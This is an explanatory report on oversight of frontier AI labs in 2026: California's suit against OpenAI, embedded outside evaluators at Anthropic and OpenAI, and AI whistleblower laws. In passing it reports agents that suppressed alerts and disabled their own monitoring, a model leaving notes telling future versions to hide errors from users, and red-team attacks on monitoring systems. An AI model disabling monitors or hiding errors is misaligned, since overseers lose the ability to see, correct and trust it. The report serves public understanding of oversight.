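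OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He cited detailed technical and independent reports as examples of OpenAI's efforts to be transparent, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The outside report is fair evidence that OpenAI was willing to let others study the attack. But OpenAI didn't let METR assess its safeguards or oversight, so the report can't show that they were adequate, and it doesn't support Bonta's claim that they were inadequate.

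The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, the state got almost nothing new despite its legal powers, while OpenAI voluntarily gave METR about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI had less to fear from METR, which had agreed on a narrow set of questions and let the company remove secrets before publication. Bonta had agreed to neither condition and could use whatever he found to seek penalties. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

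Some of Bonta's evidence comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. He cites its disclosure in early October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Korbak had been warning about a closely related problem before he lost his job. OpenAI's lawyers might conclude from the lawsuit that the company should publish less. METR's investigators were worried about this kind of deterrent. However, Bonta also complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full extent of the incidents, and publishing less would strengthen that part of his case. By mid-November no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

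## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days inside OpenAI. On 12 September 2026, just over two weeks after they published their report, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", meaning roughly the same tools, data and colleagues that the company's own risk assessors have. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as how the finished models behaved. Anthropic would give evaluators this access whether or not other developers did.

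Amodei made the proposal in an essay about slowing AI down and called it the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. A company that holds back a training run can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same unless somebody looks inside them. According to thezvi, Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic. Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No".

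### What evaluators asked for

Six days after the pledges, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent. No frontier developer owns or governs it, it does no other significant business with them, and it accepts no reward that depends on its findings. It keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
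2. Each developer lets in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publicly describe their methods, findings, access and terms, subject to limited redactions. They can also speak to the developer's board without a manager filtering what they say.
4. The developer does not retaliate over an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator can count on funding afterwards.
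5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees. Customers' data is an exception.

Amodei's pledge had addressed the fifth condition, since he wanted evaluators to see what employees see, but it left open who would decide what the evaluators could publish. The letter was also partly an opening position for negotiations. Its signatories included famous academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, but also Jacob Steinhardt, whose organisation Transluce would soon be working inside OpenAI.

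Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against the people in charge of them, particularly emphasised the right to explain the conditions and limits of its own work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. The right is meant as a fallback, so that if a company insists on withholding evidence, readers can at least find out that evidence is missing and how much this weakens the conclusions.

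### The argument over publication

By mid-October, Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing with evaluators about who would control the reports. Both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

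The same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes its model much cheaper to train but also harder to monitor. Its rivals would want to know about the method, but an evaluator who can't mention it may be unable to explain why she is worried about the model.

Developers also have to consider whether an evaluator can protect their secrets from theft. In an August 2026 notice in its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents from that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target.

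On 14 October METR published its own proposal. It said that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators should be able to tell readers about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's terms

Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it, with internal approval,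 when the stakes justify doing so.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic has no veto and can only require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. In return, the six METR staff work apart from the rest of the organization. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the six.

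So far only METR has the fullest access, and other evaluators start with much less. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs permission to publish, much as OpenAI's testers did according to the 2025 contract excerpts. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without permission, subject to redactions they could publicly challenge.

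Limiting an evaluator's access and freedom at first makes sense when a company doesn't yet know whether it can trust the evaluator with secrets. But Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more of both after the review. SecureBio therefore has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic is deciding whether to expand SecureBio's role.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and says that the company is in early discussions with several others. One of these is Hugging Face, which has itself experienced a test going wrong.

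### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls its pilot embedded assessors. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
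- Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI to monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour.

OpenAI and Apollo broke Apollo's question into four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. There is some reason to doubt at least one of these claims. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

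For this work Apollo gets relevant code, data and training records, and can query versions of a model saved partway through training. Its access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

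METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only on the one training run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked those systems and found new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring had also found several.

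Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what an evaluator gave up. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, however serious. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

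The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | No mention of interviews |
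| Publishing | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Explaining the limits | Can publicly dispute redactions | Can explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this mattered |

OpenAI's announcement also covers cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. A cooling-off period usually makes someone wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it has examined. This could address conflicts that disclosure doesn't remove, such as that of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it.

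### When an employee reports something worrying

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells someone from Apollo that an AI agent switched off its own monitoring last month, and that her manager decided not to record it. Her account would be directly relevant to one of Apollo's four claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

If an OpenAI engineer approaches Apollo and OpenAI has not approved her as someone Apollo can talk to, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can ask OpenAI for permission to interview her, but an engineer who is worried about her manager may well prefer to say nothing.

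If OpenAI has approved her, they can talk. Apollo still can't publish what she said on the strength of the conversation. It has two ways forward:

1. Apollo can look for evidence of its own, for example in the monitoring records. This should work if the incident involved a model and period covered by the agreement. If it involved a different model, Apollo may have no right to see the records.
2. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement confirming what the engineer said. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can use the information in its report.

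If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds nothing independently, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, but it can't tell them what the engineer said. Readers would know that evidence was missing, but they might not be able to tell whether it concerned a disabled monitor or a dispute about wording.

Even when Apollo confirms the story, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details before publication. Transluce's agreement lets it take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI lists dispute resolution among its general protocols for embedded assessments, so Apollo probably has a similar option. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to fix the monitoring.

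The attestation rule has a sensible purpose. Employees can be wrong or repeat rumours about other teams, and presenting their remarks as findings would be unfair to the company and mislead readers. A journalist would ask the company for comment and then decide what to print. But under Apollo's terms, if OpenAI refuses to attest to the information, Apollo must leave it out unless it has other proof.

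Attestation may also expose the engineer. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that an agent disabled a monitor, OpenAI learns that somebody mentioned it, and only a limited number of people had permission to talk. Apollo might be able to disguise the request by asking about many incidents at once. But the engineer will probably remember that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak the month before, and that he said it was because of how he had communicated with METR.

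A similar incident at Anthropic might become known sooner. The company encourages staff to share information with METR and has given up its veto over what METR publishes about incidents, so METR could presumably report a disabled monitor unless the details fell into a redaction category. It is harder to tell from the agreement's terms whether an Anthropic engineer would feel safe telling METR.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

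Transluce says in its own announcement that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had written that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements bear out most of what it says about the terms.)

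Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that none of the evaluators could read Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message one another. Reading it would be one of the easier ways to find out what worries people at the company, including things nobody thought to mention in an interview. It would also expose a lot of material unrelated to safety, so OpenAI's reluctance isn't surprising.

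OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The lack of industry-wide standards is a poor excuse for missing a standard that Altman chose himself. He promised access like an employee's, and employees can normally talk to colleagues without getting each one approved. The argument that this is a pilot is better, because giving outsiders access to unreleased models takes preparation, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. If that happens, the November terms will look like a first step, but if the next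 round has the same restrictions, it will be fair to say that OpenAI broke the promise.

OpenAI's description of the programme gives some reason for concern. It presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement it and five other companies signed in September, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge and suspects that the company is retreating from it. He still welcomed the programme, because the evaluators are credible and no one was forcing OpenAI to let them in.

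### The first published assessment from Anthropic

Under Anthropic's more generous terms, METR had what it calls high access to study how far AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR published the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Disappointingly, it reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

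This is hard to reconcile with a promise to redact only in narrow categories. METR may have carried out the study under a separate agreement, or the categories may be broader in practice than they appeared in October. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is serious and not only commercial, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow down. But almost any good evidence on this subject would also help a competitor, so the exception covers most of what readers would want to see.

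METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore have to take more on trust than they did with METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also both unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

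Even so, the findings had some effect. NPR reported that a recent study of how Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development had worried people in the field about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Such a warning is more credible from an outsider who has seen the evidence than from the company, which might be boasting.

OpenAI's programme will take longer to judge by its results. Transluce doesn't start until December. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on tests, internal use and whether people could detect subversive reasoning. Apollo says each report will list the questions it could not assess.

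It isn't clear how far the other large developers have got. Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published terms detailed enough to compare with Anthropic's or OpenAI's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, all three signed the White House Accord, under which companies are to arrange independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum letter welcomed company leaders' calls for embedded evaluators, and linked to posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns xAI.

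### Money and dependence

METR charges nothing for its assessments and needs the companies' money less than most evaluators do. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much from other sources, it could still pay its staff if it lost every AI company's goodwill. But it could not do the same work, because donations cannot buy permission to work inside Anthropic.

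This is close to the strongest part of Gyges' objection, which is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and lacks the independence an auditor must have. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify an accountant, who generally couldn't audit people she had lived with or dated.

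Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto and METR separated the embedded team from its other staff. Those changes help with publication and leaks but don't address friendships between evaluators and company staff, and it's hard to think of a contract that would. METR could keep people with close ties off a particular assessment, but it would then lose some of those who understand the company best.

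Transluce also refuses payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That may be useful for safety, since the researchers who train a model can fix it, but it is a different service from telling the public whether the model is safe.

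Accenture has the most obvious commercial tie. Its AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture also helps large companies adopt Claude, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. A damaging report from Faculty could make Claude harder for Accenture to sell.

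Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet that test, because it is very large and has many other sources of income. It would have more trouble meeting the Forum's condition, which rules out other significant commercial business with a frontier developer, whether or not the evaluator depends on it. The Forum's condition seems better here, because an evaluator can want to keep a client's business without depending on it.

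In all these arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, a concern that experts also raised with Reuters. So far both have chosen at least some organisations with a record of criticising them, but they are not obliged to choose the same ones next year.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both defend embedded evaluators by comparing them to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic concedes that the comparison isn't perfect, Clubic reports.

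Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Six people with an employee's access have as many documents to read as an employee, and must also design their own tests. Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up, and to miss whatever they don't have time to examine. METR's investigators had the same trouble at OpenAI, where they handed much of their reading to AI agents.

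Examiners also have legal powers, so a bank can't end their visit because it dislikes a finding, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Even so, examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, did not always stand up to the banks they worked in.

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim interviewed staff and reported that the institution was too deferential to the banks it supervised and that its employees were afraid to contradict their superiors. Examiners needed the banks' cooperation to get information, which encouraged them to avoid confrontation. One employee told Beim he had seen examiners begin to adopt a bank's point of view within three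 weeks.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011, after Beim's report, and became one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion and fired her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it fired her over her performance. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in 2014. A judge dismissed her lawsuit that year, ruling that the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint.

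The recordings don't settle whether Segarra was right about Goldman or good at her job. But Beim's findings don't depend on her case, and they are a warning for METR. The New York Fed's examiners didn't need an invitation, and no bank could cut off their salaries. They still became deferential, apparently because they worked beside the bank's staff every day and relied on them for information. METR's team does both and also has to worry about being invited back.

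METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, which is that it can publish its findings. American law generally keeps examiners' findings confidential, so outsiders could rarely tell that supervisors were too lenient until something went wrong. Readers can compare METR's reports with other evidence about Anthropic and complain if the reports seem too lenient, as long as the redactions leave enough to compare.

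Segarra's case also involves a kind of retaliation that the Forum's letter does not address. The letter's signatories want to protect evaluators from the companies they examine, but Segarra lost her job at the regulator, not at Goldman. A METR researcher who thought her colleagues were too lenient with Anthropic would need to be able to say so without fearing for her job at METR.

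## Whistleblower laws for AI in California, the European Union and the US Congress

Carmen Segarra's lawsuit failed because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her complaint. AI researchers can easily run into the same problem. Most American states protect only employees who report a violation of law, and a company usually does not break American law by releasing a model that its own staff find hard to monitor.

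Federal law leaves a similar gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken a rule, but only for federal employees. Laws for private employees mostly cover particular offences, such as securities fraud. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body beforehand. It's unclear whether any law would have protected her. New York is an exception among the states because it protects warnings of significant harm to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

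Legislators can protect people who warn about dangerous conduct even if that conduct is legal, or they can make the conduct illegal so that ordinary whistleblower law applies. California has done some of each. The EU relies mainly on making conduct illegal, while the main bill in Congress would protect the people who give warnings.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its framework or misleads the public about it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

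Before SB 53, an employee who knew that her company had ignored its own safety rules often had no illegal act to report. Now any employee, whatever her job, can report such a breach to a government agency and claim protection under California's general whistleblower law.

A smaller group can also report dangers that break no law. SB 53 calls them covered employees and defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

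- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Institute for Law & AI points out how hard it would be for an employee to know whether the law protects her. "Covered employee" could mean anyone who works on information security or only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. She also has to judge whether a danger nobody has seen before could kill 51 people rather than 49 in a single incident. The danger from a cyberattack doesn't count, however large, if a person ordered the model to carry it out.

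Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not explicitly protect someone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

The larger developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. The duty to inform directors could matter at OpenAI, whose own policy gave dissatisfied staff no direct route to the board's safety committee. But if only a few people may use the channel, the company may be able to guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it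 from trying to find out.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so.

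Commentators disagree about how much an employee could win. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long court disputes because SB 53 doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages or set a proper time limit for claims. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an employee could get damages, but considers the state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000, far too small to deter a company with over $500 million in revenue.

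It's also unclear what would happen after a report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee might therefore be protected from dismissal without anyone being required to act on her warning.

### How the California bill became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law leaves contractors out, although AI companies often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

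Nobody has said publicly who asked for these changes. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office would not name those involved. The newspaper then requested legislative records and received an archive of letters in which opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions.

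According to a later California Assembly analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. These positions don't show who got contractors removed from the bill's whistleblower protections. Legislators may have removed them to match California's general whistleblower law, which doesn't cover contractors either.

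### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and member states implement it through national law. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. It covers both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, which helps an employee who suspects her company is following the letter of the Act but not its intent.

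The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect the public on a large scale. The accompanying code of practice lists losing control of a model among those risks. An employee must connect her concern to one of the Act's duties, but she doesn't have to estimate how many people could die, as she does in California.

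The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors and their staff, board members, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former workers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI regrets that SB 53 does not protect relatives, because both members of a couple in the San Francisco Bay Area often work in AI.

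Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and normally up to three months to say what they have done about it. A whistleblower can also go straight to an authority. The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for this in November 2025, which accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the Office send questions back. For the tool's first eight months, the Office could promise confidentiality, but the Directive's protection against retaliation didn't yet cover people who reported breaches of the AI Act.

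Unlike SB 53, the Directive sometimes protects people who go public. It protects them if they have already reported to an authority and got no appropriate response in time. It also protects them if they go public at once because they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, that an authority would do nothing, or that reporting to it would expose them to retaliation. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, her employer has to prove that it had another reason for how it treated her.

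Most people who build frontier models work in the United States, which probably limits the Directive more than anything in its text. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, and her report may lead to an investigation. But if her American employer dismisses her for it, she would probably struggle to enforce the Directive's ban on retaliation, whereas a colleague in Dublin or Paris would be in a much better position to do so.

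### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Congress. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two broadly defined types of problem.

An "AI violation" is an AI-related breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about poor security at OpenAI would probably have counted as a report of an AI security vulnerability.

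People could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, their supervisors, or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Anyone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

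Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and no employer could force a whistleblower into arbitration before she used them. This would have partly helped some people who signed OpenAI's old exit agreements. A former employee could have told Congress about a danger, and OpenAI could not lawfully have punished her for it. But Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise the company in public, and the bill doesn't protect that. He would have faced much the same choice between his equity and his freedom to speak.

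AIWI wants Congress to add protection for people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. It also wants an explicit ban on contracts that discourage reporting, similar to a rule the SEC already enforces. A clause can deter an employee even if no court would uphold it, because she may not know it is unenforceable or may not want to pay a lawyer to find out.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. That bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

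If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so a new version could well find support.

Congress could also weaken California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace state safety laws for frontier AI with federal rules. The package's original draft included whistleblower protections. It isn't clear whether the package would displace SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are part of California's labour law.

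### A conversation with an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at a Californian company thinks its newest model is becoming harder to monitor. She mentions this to a METR evaluator working in the building. The company finds out and fires her for sharing confidential information.

Neither law would normally protect that conversation, and nor would the federal bill. Even if her worry is serious enough to qualify, she has told the wrong person:

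| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU Directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected if she uses the company's reporting channel; otherwise less certain | Protected |
| A government authority | Protected if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if it is the AI Office or a national authority responsible for the Act | Protected if it is a regulator or law enforcement agency |
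| A member of Congress | Unclear | Not protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not normally protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Protected in limited circumstances | Not protected |

Small changes to the facts could change the result. If the evaluator came from CAISI, the American testing institute, the researcher could argue under SB 53 that she had told a federal authority. That argument would be weaker under the federal bill, because CAISI is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. The EU lets companies hire an outsider to run their internal reporting channel, so a company could hire METR to do this, which would make the conversation a protected report.

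An employee worried about poor monitoring of an AI model may also struggle to show that her concern qualifies for protection. Under California's SB 53, she would need to connect the poor monitoring to a specific danger that the model will escape control and cause a catastrophe. Her case would be much easier to make if the company's published framework promised to keep its models monitorable, because she could then report that the company had broken that promise. Under the federal bill, she would need to show that she reasonably believed the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

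External evaluators have even less protection in the United States. SB 53 does not cover people who work for evaluation providers. The federal bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays for the work. METR refuses payment for its evaluations, so a developer could argue that METR's staff are not its contractors and that the bill does not protect them. However, METR does accept free use of models, which a court might count as compensation. The EU Directive would protect a contractor's staff who reported a breach to the AI Office, though METR's unpaid status could also raise doubts about whether its staff qualify.

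Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR. If he sued under SB 53, he would do better to rely on his earlier warnings inside the company than on that communication. He would have to show that the warnings were serious enough to qualify for protection and that they contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information.

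### Evidence from corporate fraud

These AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud, which researchers have studied for much longer.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It used shareholder lawsuits to identify the frauds, then press reports and other records to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties.

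The study could include only exposed frauds, so it can't show how many employees noticed something and kept quiet. The 82% figure also relies largely on the employees' own accounts and leaves out those who stayed anonymous, who may have fared better. Still, the study suggests that employees find things that professional watchdogs miss and often suffer badly for reporting them.

Dyck and colleagues also found some evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The law is especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

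Congress extended whistleblower rewards to financial markets in 2010. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC's whistleblower reward programme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies that had not faced such rewards before, relative to companies that had. The latter were already subject to state laws that reward whistleblowers, because state pension funds owned their shares.

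This is better evidence than a simple comparison of fraud before and after 2010, because Congress was also changing many other financial rules at the time. But researchers can't observe fraud that nobody detects, and they can't easily separate the effect of the awards from the effect of the protections that came with them.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Andrew Call and colleagues, 2018) found that cases with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. This may be because whistleblowers supplied better evidence, or because they were more willing to come forward about the worst frauds.

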